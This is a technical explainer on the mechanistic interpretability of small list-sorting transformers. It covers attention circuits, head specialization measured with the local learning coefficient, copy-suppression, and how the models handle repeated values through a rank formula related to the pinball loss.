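In the simple account, the model outputs whichever number gets the most attention, but McDougall's model often doesn't. When three values $x < y < z$ in the list are close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model correctly outputs $y$. Vlad K., whose entry McDougall judged the best, noticed this and worked out why it doesn't cause mistakes.

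Close values are hard for the QK circuit to separate because their scores are similar. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* illustrates this with a sorted list that contains 10, 12 and 15. If the scores in the row for 10 fall in a straight line, the score of 12 exceeds the score of 15 by three times the slope. If the 15 were a 13, the difference would be only a third as large, and a small irregularity in the table could give 13 the higher score.

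The OV circuit makes up for this. Attending to a number raises that number's logit most, but it also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones. Attention to $z$ therefore raises the logit of $y$, and attention to $y$ lowers the logit of $z$.

McDougall gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the numbers in this example are invented. The current token is 20, and the list also contains 21 and 22. The head puts 45% of its attention on 21 and 55% on 22, even though 21 should come next. Full attention to a number raises that number's logit by 10, raises the logit of the integer one smaller by 4, and lowers the logit of the integer one larger by 4.

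| Output token | From attention to 21 | From attention to 22 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 22 | 0.45 × (−4) = −1.8 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 3.7 |

The model correctly predicts 21. If the OV circuit only copied, the logits would be 4.5 for 21 and 5.5 for 22, and the model would skip 21.

We can also work out how much misplaced attention the correction can absorb. Let $p$ be the attention on $y$ and $1-p$ the attention on $z$. Let $d$ be the amount by which an attended number raises its own logit, $u$ the amount by which it raises the number below, and $v$ the amount by which it lowers the number above. The logit of $y$ is $pd + (1-p)u$ and the logit of $z$ is $(1-p)d - pv$. The first is larger when

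$$p\,(d+v) > (1-p)\,(d-u)$$

With $d = 10$ and $u = v = 4$, this becomes $14p > 6(1-p)$, so the 21 needs only 30% of the attention. The model can still output the correct number when its QK score is as much as $\log(14/6) \approx 0.85$ lower than the competing number's. With plain copying, its score would have to be higher.

The correction is useful mainly for close neighbours, where the difference in QK scores can be too small for the head to attend to the right number. When $z$ is much larger than $y$, attending to $z$ no longer raises the logit of $y$, but the difference in scores is usually large enough. The correction also raises the logits of numbers that are not in the list. In the example, attending fully to a 22 would add 4 to the logit of 21 even if the list contained no 21. This is harmless because the logit of 22 would rise by 10.

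Something similar may be visible in the Urdshals' one-head model. After about 1,000 training steps, long after accuracy had reached 100%, stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in its OV table. Along such a stripe, the effect of an attended number on another number's logit depends only on the difference between the two. A correction that works the same way for every value would have this form. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* interprets the stripes more generally, as reflecting the symmetry of the task and being simpler than the noisier pattern they replace. Removing the stripes and then testing the model on lists with close values could show whether the stripes do the correcting.

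An attention map alone would therefore be misleading about this model, since it would show apparent mistakes on lists that the model sorts correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues report the same kind of mismatch in some of their two-layer transformers, which sometimes predict the correct next number even though another number gets the most attention. Those models have MLPs, and Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the few numbers receiving a non-trivial share of attention form a candidate set, from which the MLPs and the unembedding select the answer. McDougall's model has no MLPs, so its OV circuit has to make this selection.

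### Large jumps between neighbours

The correction for close values does not help when the next larger value is far away. With the invented QK table from the beginning, suppose the list is 7 5 17 3 instead of 7 5 12 3. The first three outputs are still 3, 5 and 7. At the 7, the next value is 17, which is 10 higher and so has a score of −10. The 3, the 5 and the 7, which the head should ignore, have the same score. Each of them is now in both the input and the output, so each gets twice as much attention as the 17. If the OV circuit only copies, the model will repeat an old number. To avoid this, the numbers already in the output must score far enough below the next value.

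More generally, let the scores of larger values fall by $\beta$ per unit, and let all other values have a score of $-B$. For the next value, at a distance $g$, to get more attention than the two copies of the current token, the table must satisfy

$$\beta g < B - \log 2$$

A steeper slope separates close neighbours better but shortens the longest jump the head can make. A table could avoid this conflict with a very large $B$, or with scores that level off at long distances. But training improves the scores for long jumps only to the extent that the training lists contain them.

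In random lists they hardly ever do. With ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50, the average gap is about 4.7. The probability that a gap is larger than some number $m$ is

$$P(g > m) = \binom{51-m}{10} \Big/ \binom{51}{10}$$

About one gap in 200 is 20 or more, and only about one in 20,000 is 30 or more. The largest possible gap is 42, which occurs in lists such as 0 1 … 8 50 and has a probability of about one in 13 billion. McDougall identified lists with large gaps as the adversarial examples for his model because they are rare in training, according to his explanation.

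*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* measured this weakness in a model with the same design. The Urdshals divided the part of the QK tables above the diagonal into nine regions. The five regions next to the diagonal cover 99.1% of the steps from one number to the next in the training data, and their mean losses are between 0.022 and 0.039. Three regions farther away cover the other 0.9%, which are all large jumps, and their mean losses are 0.30, 0.58 and 0.62. A loss of 0.03 corresponds to a typical probability of 97% on the correct token, and a loss of 0.6 to about 55%. No step in the training data fell in the ninth region, which is also far from the diagonal.

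The scores are less orderly in these distant regions. Near the diagonal they fall as the key grows, as the lookup requires, but in two of the four distant regions they rise on average, which favours the wrong one of two candidates. Higher loss does not always mean a wrong prediction, and the Urdshals do not report how many of these steps the model gets wrong. But the pattern fits McDougall's explanation well, because the model does worst where it had the fewest training examples.

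Qi and Zhong's model shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14 leave out only five, so the largest possible gap is 6. Only nine of the 3,003 sorted lists contain such a gap, all of the form 0, 1, …, $x$, $x+6$, …, 14. For a given query token $q$, the number just written, the QK circuit makes the model attend more to $q$ itself than to any key 6 or more above it. This matters only when the number that should follow is exactly 6 above $q$, because larger gaps can't occur.

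The input with the highest loss was indeed a permutation of 0, 6, 7, …, 14. This list may be the hardest of the nine because the eight numbers above 6 also compete for attention. The model still sorts all nine correctly. Qi and Zhong think this is most likely because all nine occurred in training. If so, the model gets them right through small adjustments to individual cases, and we can infer little from its success about how the lookup would handle gaps absent from training.

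Which gaps are hard for a model depends on the lists it trained on. In Qi and Zhong's data, two thirds of all gaps are 1, so consecutive numbers are the easiest case. Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists with few small gaps. Some of their models sort without the second attention layer, and these fail on lists of consecutive integers, even short ones.

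## How several heads divide the sorting work during training

One head is enough to sort ten distinct numbers, yet McDougall's two-head model divides the numbers between its heads. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* examines how this division develops. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals trained models of the same design and compared their QK and OV tables at successive points in training. They then varied the lists, the number of heads and the training settings to see which changed the outcome.

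Their standard model has one layer, two heads and layer normalization. It trains on 150,000 lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, in batches of 512. Training uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

### From overlapping heads to separate ranges

In the first hundred or so steps, the loss falls steeply and the model learns to sort. A positive diagonal, the sign of copying, starts to form in the OV table of each head.

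The loss then levels off. The diagonals are now clear, but they overlap, so for many numbers both heads do the same job.

From about step 1,000, the heads divide the numbers between them. Each head's OV diagonal stays positive only in certain unbroken ranges, and the other head covers the ranges in between. During this stage, the loss falls a little further on ordinary lists but not on a test set of lists with unusually small gaps, so the improvement is specific to the kind of list the model trains on. The QK tables change more slowly and settle into matching blocks long after the heads have split the numbers.

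### A measure of simplicity

The Urdshals argue that the divided solution is simpler than the overlapping one. Their main evidence is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A trained model sits near the bottom of a basin in the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights, and the LLC measures how narrow that basin is. In a broad basin, many slightly different settings of the weights work almost equally well, so the solution is simpler in the sense that its weights can be less exact.

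To define the LLC, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings around a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this volume shrinks approximately as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less than $\lambda$. If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the values of $w$ with a loss below 0.0001 lie between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval ten times as wide. The widths are proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/2 for the narrow basin and 1/4 for the broad one.

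Nobody can compute this volume directly for thousands of weights, so the Urdshals sample many weight settings close to the trained ones and measure how much higher the loss is on average. The estimate is imperfect because the theory applies to a minimum, which a model in training never quite reaches, and because the result depends on sampling settings that researchers choose partly by rule of thumb. The Urdshals therefore rely on whether the LLC rises or falls and give little weight to its exact value.

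In the standard model, the LLC rises while the model learns to sort, stays level while the heads overlap, and falls as they separate. The circuit rank, a cruder measure, falls at about the same time. It is the sum of the ranks of the QK and OV tables, where a table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it.

The timing fits the idea that dividing the numbers among heads simplifies the model, but does not prove it. The LLC of a one-head model also falls slightly at around step 1,000, even though that model cannot divide the numbers among heads. In an earlier report on the project, *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the Urdshals concede that this doesn't fit well with the rest of their interpretation, and add that the size of the fall is not proportional to the amount of specialization.

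*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks the LLC throughout the training of language models to test whether the shape of the basin changes when a model's structure does. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) calculated separate coefficients for the components of a two-layer language model. Separate coefficients could also help with the sorting models, because a single LLC for the whole network can't show which head became simpler.

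### Three end states

Two-head models do not always divide the numbers. Depending on the training lists, they usually reach one of three end states:

| End state | What the heads do | OV diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary-splitting | Each head copies the numbers in its own ranges | Positive in different ranges |
| Copy-suppression | One head copies all numbers, and the other lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to | Positive in one head, negative in the other |
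| One-head sorting | One head does all the work | Positive in one head, close to zero in the other |

In copy-suppression, the two heads have similar QK tables, so they attend to roughly the same numbers, but they have opposite effects on the output. In one-head sorting, the entries in the second head's tables are orders of magnitude smaller than those in the first head's.

The Urdshals classified the models by looking at the tables, which leaves room for subjective judgement. They later calculated the weaker head's share of the total weight size for both heads. This share fell in a separate range for each of the three groups, although the classification had not used it.

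A model trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2 shows how copy-suppression develops. The heads first overlap in the numbers they handle, then divide the numbers into ranges as in the standard model, but the ranges are smaller and more numerous. Head 1's ranges keep shrinking, and head 2 takes over the numbers they no longer cover. When head 1 copies almost no numbers, its OV diagonal turns negative for all numbers.

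The change seems to go only one way. When the Urdshals continued training a vocabulary-splitting model on the small-gap lists, it switched to copy-suppression, but a copy-suppressing model trained further on ordinary lists did not switch back. They suggest two related reasons. Copy-suppression has a much lower LLC, which corresponds to a broader basin that may be harder to leave. There is also a gradual path from splitting to suppression, because one head's ranges can shrink little by little, but no equally gradual path back.

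### How the gaps select an end state

Ordinary random lists have a mean gap of about 4.7 and a variance of 14.7. To change these figures, the Urdshals removed widely spaced lists from the training data, built lists from a restricted range of gaps, or changed the number of elements per list.

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spaced lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
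| Fewer removed | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| Fewer still | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.9 to 6.3 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Gaps from 2 up to a limit of 6 to 11 | 4.0 to 5.1 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One-head sorting |
| Gaps from 2 up to a limit of 12 to 19 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Gaps from 2 up to a limit of 21 to 27 | 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Random lists of 23 or 25 numbers | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.3 | One-head sorting |
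| Random lists of 4 to 22 numbers | 2.3 to 10.7 | 2.6 to 65.2 | Vocabulary-splitting |

The lists with a restricted range of gaps give the clearest evidence that variance matters, because the mean gap hardly changes once the limit is 9 or more. As the variance rises from 4.9 to 11.0, the end state changes from one-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting. The mean matters too, since a variance of 3.9 leads to vocabulary-splitting when the mean gap is 2.7 but to one-head sorting when it is 4.8.

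The Urdshals explain the order by how much a second head helps. When the gaps are all similar, one head sorts almost as well as two, and weight decay shrinks the other head's weights. A head with very small weights can't be the main copier for any range of numbers, but it can still slightly adjust the stronger head's output, and it becomes a suppressor. If the lists are even more uniform, the adjustments no longer reduce the loss enough to offset the decay, and the second head practically disappears.

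This account is plausible, but the mean and variance do not fully determine the end state. Lists of ten numbers with a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 lead to copy-suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with almost the same figures lead to one-head sorting, so list length or the exact shape of the gap distribution must also matter. Some thresholds are also less sharp than they appear in the table, which gives the most common end state even though different random seeds sometimes led to different ones. The Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on the strength of weight decay, which they did not vary systematically.

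### Why smaller gaps lead to smaller ranges

Among the models that split the vocabulary into ranges, those trained on smaller gaps have more and smaller ranges. The Urdshals explain this with the slope of the QK table. If the scores of larger numbers fall by $\beta$ per unit, as in the next-larger lookup, the nearer of two candidates $g$ apart gets $e^{\beta g}$ times as much attention as the other.

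Suppose a confident choice requires the top candidate to get 20 times the weight of the next, which takes a score difference of about 3. The slope must then be at least 0.6 if the candidates are 5 apart, or 1.5 if they are 2 apart.

The steeper slope limits the size of a range. If the scores in a row can fall by only 6 in total, a slope of 0.6 can continue for 10 numbers but a slope of 1.5 for only 4. A head's scores matter mainly for the numbers it copies, so when two heads take turns, each needs a steep slope only within its own ranges. Having more, shorter ranges allows steeper slopes.

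To test this, the Urdshals measured the slope in each region of the QK tables where a head copies:

$$\nabla = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k-j}$$

The sum runs over the region's $N$ rows, and $w_{i,j}$ and $w_{i,k}$ are the first and last entries of row $i$ within the region. The measure weights each region by how often the training data used it, then divides the total by the average size of the QK weights so that a model can't get a higher value just by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

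If the argument is right, this slope multiplied by the mean gap should be about the same in every model. The line that fits the results best is

$$\text{slope} \times \text{mean gap} = 0.004 \times \text{mean gap} + 0.468$$

The mean gaps that led to vocabulary-splitting run from 2.3 to 18.3. Over that eightfold increase, the line rises by 13%, from about 0.48 to 0.54. The ranges also change as predicted. When the Urdshals increased the vocabulary from 52 tokens to 202, the number of ranges stayed the same and each became larger. When they doubled the list length from 10 to 20, the ranges became smaller and more numerous.

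The Urdshals name three approximations in their argument: all gaps in the training lists equal the mean, scores fall in a straight line along each row, and all rows within a region are equally common. The argument also relies on a head copying every number in a region equally strongly, and it leaves out the OV circuit's correction for close neighbours, which can allow a shallower slope. The evidence is a correlation across models. The Urdshals did not change the slopes in a trained model to test whether it then sorted different gaps best.

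### What the suppressing head does

One head lowers the logits of the numbers the other head copies, which makes the model slightly more confident in its correct predictions. The Urdshals tested this by replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset. Without the suppressing head, the model's accuracy stayed the same, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions had higher entropy, meaning the probability was less concentrated on one token.

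This is odd, because subtracting some of what the other head adds would make the model less confident if both heads had the same attention pattern. An invented example shows how different patterns could make it more confident. The copying head puts 80% of its attention on the right number and 20% on a rival, and adds 10 times these weights to the logits, which gives 8 and 2. The suppressing head subtracts 2 times its own attention weights. With the same attention pattern, it would leave logits of 6.4 and 1.6, and the lead would shrink from 6 to 4.8. If it puts 30% on the right number and 70% on the rival, the logits are 7.4 and 0.6, and the lead grows to 6.8. The heads' attention could differ in this way because their QK tables are similar but not identical. The Urdshals did not test what causes the effect.

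The name copy-suppression comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied a head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The paper describes three steps: earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends back to that word, and the head lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

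McDougall and colleagues found that the head makes GPT-2 Small less confident. It raises the entropy of the model's predictions and lowers a measure of overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite.

The Urdshals suggest that suppression raises or lowers confidence, whichever reduces the loss. Their sorting model is always right, so it benefits from more confidence, while GPT-2 is often wrong and benefits from less. The idea fits both models, but these are only two cases, and training favours any component that reduces the loss. McDougall and colleagues also warn that the effect on confidence may be incidental, and that such heads may form to counter naive copying.

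The two mechanisms also differ in structure. GPT-2's suppressing heads come after the copying heads and respond to what those heads have predicted. Ablating the copying heads leaves less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. In one task, this effect accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The sorting model's two heads work in parallel on the same input, so ablating one cannot change the other's output.

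Copying comes before suppression in some language models too. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, in *Copying Before Suppression*. The models must complete sentences about two people with the name that occurs once rather than the one that occurs twice. Early in training, copying heads favour the repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly only 31.7% of the time. A suppressing head develops later. Transplanting its mature weights into the early checkpoints of three models recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the difference between the two names' logits. Suppression helps to correct wrong answers in these models, whereas the sorting model gets the same answers right with or without it.

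### More heads and different training settings

In models with three heads, two divide the numbers between them and the third becomes a suppressor. In models with four, two divide the numbers, one suppresses, and the fourth eventually copies the whole vocabulary and does most of the sorting. These models were trained on ordinary lists, which lead two-head models to split the vocabulary, so suppression can also arise when a model has more heads than it needs.

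Vocabulary-splitting also occurs without weight decay. The tables are noisier and the division is weaker, but the LLC still falls as the heads specialize, and the model reaches the lowest loss of all. The Urdshals take this as evidence that networks tend towards simpler solutions even without explicit pressure, though they acknowledge that their training algorithm, Adam, may itself provide some pressure.

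Removing layer normalization greatly slows learning. The tables first settle into a very regular pattern with a low circuit rank, but accuracy is then only about 20%, so a low rank can mean that a model is too simple to sort. The heads divide the numbers much later, and accuracy reaches about 90% after 60,000 steps. With weight decay also removed, the model reaches 100% accuracy, but its tables are noisier and its heads only partly divide the numbers.

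The Urdshals also trained a model on faulty answers, swapping neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists with a probability of 40% divided by the difference between them. The LLC did not fall, and the heads developed roughly opposite OV tables. Because their QK tables differed, the Urdshals do not count this as ordinary copy-suppression.

A reader of *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* asked for stronger controls, such as training on completely random output orders. The Urdshals replied that they wanted to vary the amount of noise, but had no strong intuition about how random data would affect the loss landscape. The reader also questioned their measure of translational symmetry, which compares how much a table's entries vary along the diagonal and across it. The Urdshals answered that sorting should depend only on the difference between two numbers, so entries along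 a diagonal should be alike. They agreed that the exact formula was somewhat arbitrary, and expected a measure based on standard deviations to give similar results.

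## Repeated values and sorting by rank

The next-larger lookup always moves on to a larger number, so it drops repeated values and turns the list 2 2 5 into 2 5. Only about one in 2,800 lists of ten random digits has no repeats, so this problem affects nearly all of them. The correct choice between another 2 and a 5 depends on whether the model has already written as many 2s as the input contains.

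### The limit for one layer without positions

Gatmiry and colleagues state that a single attention layer without positional encodings cannot sort lists with duplicates, because it would have to keep track of how many copies of each value to output. Two short lists are enough to prove this. Let $t$ be smaller than $u$:

| Input list | Sequence so far | Tokens in the sequence | Correct next output |
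|---|---|---|---|
| t t t u | t t t u SEP t | four t, one u, one SEP | t |
| t t u | t t u SEP t t | four t, one u, one SEP | u |

The current token is $t$ in both cases, so the query is the same. The head averages over the same collection of tokens with the same weights, and the direct path adds the same amount, so the logits are identical. The model must therefore get at least one of the two lists wrong. Extra heads don't help, and neither does an MLP after the attention layer, because it receives the same vector both times.

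The proof compares a list of four with a list of three, but if every list has the same known length $K$, the counts determine the input. Each number below $t$ occurs twice as often in the sequence as in the input, and each number above $t$ occurs equally often in both, so the remaining places in the input must contain $t$. With $K = 4$, the tokens in the table can only come from t t t u. The claim by Gatmiry and colleagues therefore holds for models that must handle several lengths, but not for a model that sorts lists of only one length.

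*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves a broader limit that applies at any depth. Its transformers process the input with one stack of layers and produce the output with another. Without positional encodings, such a model gives the same outputs for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in the same proportions. It therefore cannot sort both 2 5 and 2 2 5 5, because the second output should be 5 for the first list and 2 for the second.

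This result doesn't apply directly to the single-sequence format, because SEP occurs once regardless of list length and so changes the proportions. Causal attention also gives deeper models a way to avoid the limitation. Output tokens can attend to SEP, but input tokens can't, because they come before it. After one layer, a 2 in the output can therefore have a different vector from a 2 in the input, and a second layer could count the two kinds separately. This depends on SEP. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that a causal transformer without positional encodings, whatever its size, produces the same output at every step of a run of identical tokens.

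A transformer can use positional information to break ties. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Its basic sorting program counts how many tokens are smaller than each input token, and a second attention layer moves the token to the place with that number. For 2 2 5 the counts are 0, 0 and 2, so both 2s go to the first place and nothing goes to the second. To avoid this, a variant of the program adds a small multiple of each token's index to its value. With a multiple of 0.01, the values become 2.00, 2.01 and 5.02, and the counts become 0, 1 and 2. An earlier program by Weiss and colleagues, which *Tracr* quotes, counts an equal token as smaller if it comes earlier in the list.

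### Finding the element of a given rank

Qi and Zhong trained models with positional encodings, but only one attention layer and no MLP. One model uses bidirectional attention to sort lists of one to ten digits. It outputs the whole sorted list at once, with the element of rank $k$ at position $k$, counting from zero. It cannot use a next-larger lookup because it has no previous output to start from. The query token at position $k$ is whatever digit the input has there.

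Qi and Zhong found that this model computes each element directly from its rank. For a list $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$ and a candidate output $x$, let

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) \qquad\qquad f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

The element of rank $k$ is the $x$ for which $f_k(x)$ is largest. Each element smaller than $x$ lowers $f(x)$ by its distance from $x$, and the other elements contribute nothing. The second term increases with $x$, and increases faster for higher ranks.

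We can prove this from the slope. When $x$ increases by a small amount, each element below $x$ lowers $f(x)$ by that amount and the other elements leave it unchanged. The slope of $f_k$ is therefore

$$k + 0.5 - (\text{number of elements below } x)$$

Let $b$ be the element of rank $k$. The slope is at least 0.5 when $x$ is smaller than $b$, because at most $k$ elements are below $x$, and at most −0.5 when $x$ is larger than $b$, because at least $k+1$ elements are below $x$. The function therefore rises until $b$ and falls after it, so its only maximum is at $b$.

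For the list 2 2 5, the values are:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −9 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | **1** | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 | −6 |
| k = 1 | 0 | 1.5 | **3** | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| k = 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | **6.5** | 6 |

The maxima are at 2, 2 and 5, which is the sorted list. Repeated values need no special treatment, because the downward pull of a second 2 adds to that of the first.

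Statisticians use the same idea to find quantiles. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, charges $\tau u$ for an error $u$ of zero or more and $(\tau - 1)u$ for a negative error, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. We can write both cases as $\tau u - \min(0, u)$. Adding up the losses over the list gives

$$\sum_i \left[\tau (a_i - x) - \min(0,\, a_i - x)\right] = \tau \sum_i a_i - n\tau x - f(x)$$

With $\tau = (k+0.5)/n$, the right-hand side is a constant minus $f_k(x)$. The model's formula therefore picks the value with the lowest pinball loss at level $\tau$. For the list 2 2 5 and $k = 1$, $\tau$ is 0.5, so the formula picks the median, 2.

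An equivalent formula was already in use in machine learning. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, wanted a sorting operation that a network can train through. They choose the $i$-th largest element as the $s_j$ that maximises

$$(n + 1 - 2i)\,s_j - \sum_l |s_j - s_l|$$

If we set $k = n - i$, this is $2f_k(s_j)$ minus a constant. To make the operation differentiable, they replace the choice of the maximum with a softmax. Their method has to assign each list element to a position, so ties between equal elements need extra handling. Qi and Zhong's model only has to output the value, which is the same for both 2s.

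### The formula in the weights

Each part of $f_k$ has a counterpart in the bidirectional model's tables. Attending to a digit $d$ changes the logits along a roughly piecewise-linear curve that peaks at $d$, and the curves for all ten digits have the same slope. They match $\min(0, d - x)$ after rescaling, shifting and adding a multiple of $x$. If that multiple is the same for every token the head attends to, it adds the same linear term to the logits for every list, because attention weights sum to one, and a fixed term elsewhere in the model can cancel it.

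The sum over the list arises because the head attends about equally to each digit from 0 to 8, at almost every position and for every query token. The softmax divides the head's outputs by the total weight, but this doesn't change which output is largest.

The last term, $(k+0.5)x$, comes from a start token that Qi and Zhong place before every list. Attending to this token raises the logits of larger digits. The attention it receives relative to the digits 0 to 8 grows roughly linearly with $k$. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so the start token's score has to rise logarithmically. If the growth followed $k + 0.5$ exactly, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 9$ would multiply the relative weight by 6.3 and add about 1.85 to the score.

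The digit 9 is an exception and gets less attention than the others. Qi and Zhong point out that $\min(0, 9 - x)$ is zero for every possible output, so the model loses nothing by ignoring 9s. They also suggest that 9 and the start token may be partly interchangeable, because the curves for both rise linearly. The other exception is position 0, where the head attends more to small digits, apparently to find the minimum directly.

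The QK and OV circuits therefore divide the work differently than in the next-larger lookup, where the QK circuit selects a number and the OV circuit copies it. Here the attention map gives almost no information about the answer, and the comparison between candidates happens in the OV curves. The evidence for this is that the tables closely match the formula. Qi and Zhong did not, for instance, force more attention onto the start token to see whether the output moved up to a higher rank.

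### Accuracy and the lists that fail

Qi and Zhong tested each model on 4,000 random lists and 4,000 harder ones with more repetition, and counted a list as correct only if the whole output was right.

| Model | Lists | Loss | Random lists | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | ten digits | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Bidirectional | one to ten digits | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |

They then tried the bidirectional model on another million hard lists and found two that it could not sort. The table also includes two of the causal model's failures:

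| Model | Input | Model's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 9 0 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 0 5 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 0 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Bidirectional | 9 9 9 9 8 9 9 9 9 8 | 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 8 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Causal | 1 9 9 9 1 9 1 1 9 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 8 9 9 9 9 | 1 1 1 1 1 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Causal | 8 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 8 | 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 | 8 8 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 |

All four lists contain only two different digits, and all four errors occur where the output should switch from one to the other, which is where the formula's decisions are closest. In the first list, at $k = 1$, one element is below every candidate from 1 to 9, so the slope is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. The curve rises only gently from 0 to 9, and a small irregularity could move its peak to 5. A model that scores every digit along a curve can easily output a 5 that is not in the list, which would be unlikely if the model only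 copied.

In the second list, at $k = 1$, the slope from 8 to 9 is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, so the model should output 8 by a narrow margin. The eight 9s should not affect this slope. But if each added 0.07, they would add 0.56 in total and the model would output 9, as it did. Small errors would then add up over many copies, much as attention on a repeated rival does when a head looks for a maximum. This explanation fits the outputs, but nobody has checked it against the model's curves. Qi and Zhong expect that more training on lists with exactly two distinct numbers would probably remove these failures.

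### Why the causal model does worse

The causal model's loss is 50 times as high as the bidirectional model's. This surprised Qi and Zhong because the causal model has the easier task. Its lists always have ten elements, and it has access to its earlier outputs.

They suspect that these outputs cause its errors. The causal model seems to mix the rank formula with a version of the next-larger lookup that also uses position. Suppose the model has written $p$ of $n$ outputs and the last one was $t$. If at least $n - p$ input numbers are larger than $t$, all the remaining outputs must be larger than $t$, so the model should write the smallest of them next. Otherwise it should write $t$ again. For 2 2 5 after one output, two places remain but only one number is larger than 2, so the next output is 2. After two outputs, one place remains, so the next output is 5.

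The QK table has traces of both procedures. Among the digits 0 to 4, attention is fairly even, as the rank formula requires. Among the digits 5 to 9, the table is roughly upper-triangular, as in the next-larger lookup. The triangular pattern appears early in training. Even attention later replaces it, but only in the first few rows. Qi and Zhong attribute this to the lookup being easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The bidirectional model can't use the lookup, so it learns the rank formula from the beginning.

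To test this, they fixed the causal model's query vector so that it no longer depended on the current token. The loss fell to about 0.0003, accuracy rose to 100%, and the OV curves became piecewise linear like those of the bidirectional model. This improvement is good evidence that the model had been using the token information in the query badly. The model still has some access to earlier outputs, because the head can read them as keys and the current token reaches the logits through the direct path.

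It also raises the question of how the model gets the rank. Qi and Zhong's code also makes the query identical at every position, so attention to the start token can't grow relative to attention to the digits as $k$ increases. The positional encoding could supply the rank through the direct path, or the model could use the number of outputs already in the sequence.

A simple construction shows that such counting would be enough. Suppose the head attends equally to every token in the sequence, and the direct path contributes nothing. Each number $v$ adds a slope of 2 to the logits below $v$ and a slope of 1 above it, and SEP adds a slope of $-(2K - 0.5)$, where $K$ is the fixed length of the lists. After $p$ outputs, the total slope above the current number is then

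$$p + 0.5 - (\text{number of input elements below } x)$$

which is the slope of $f_p$. Below the current number the slope is always positive, so the highest logit belongs to the element of rank $p$.

This head can also sort the two lists from the impossibility proof if it is built for a fixed list length. With $t = 2$ and $u = 5$, the four 2s and one 5 give a slope of $4 + 2 = 6$ between 2 and 5. For $K = 3$, SEP adds −5.5, so the total is 0.5 and the model writes the 5. For $K = 4$, SEP adds −7.5, so the total is −1.5 and the model writes another 2. The construction uses no positional information, so one layer without positions can sort repeated values when the length is fixed. This doesn't show that Qi and Zhong's model works this way.

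### What a failure on repeats can reveal

A model that only looked up the next-larger value would drop every repeat, so a model that usually sorts lists with repeated values must be doing something more. But a mistake on such a list doesn't show that a model ignores repeats. The causal model wrote seven 8s where six were correct, which is a mistake in counting copies.

Failures can also come from the training data. Qi and Zhong first trained on uniformly random lists, and the causal model did badly on inputs such as 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1, often confusing 0 and 1 near the middle of the output. Only about one in 217,000 random lists of ten digits contains exactly two different digits, so a run of 9,000 batches would include about 40 such lists out of 9.2 million. Qi and Zhong then changed the sampling so that each list draws its numbers from a smaller set, either a random subset of the digits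 or all the integers from one random digit to another. In the second case, the two random digits are neighbours 18% of the time, and nearly all the resulting lists contain exactly those two digits.

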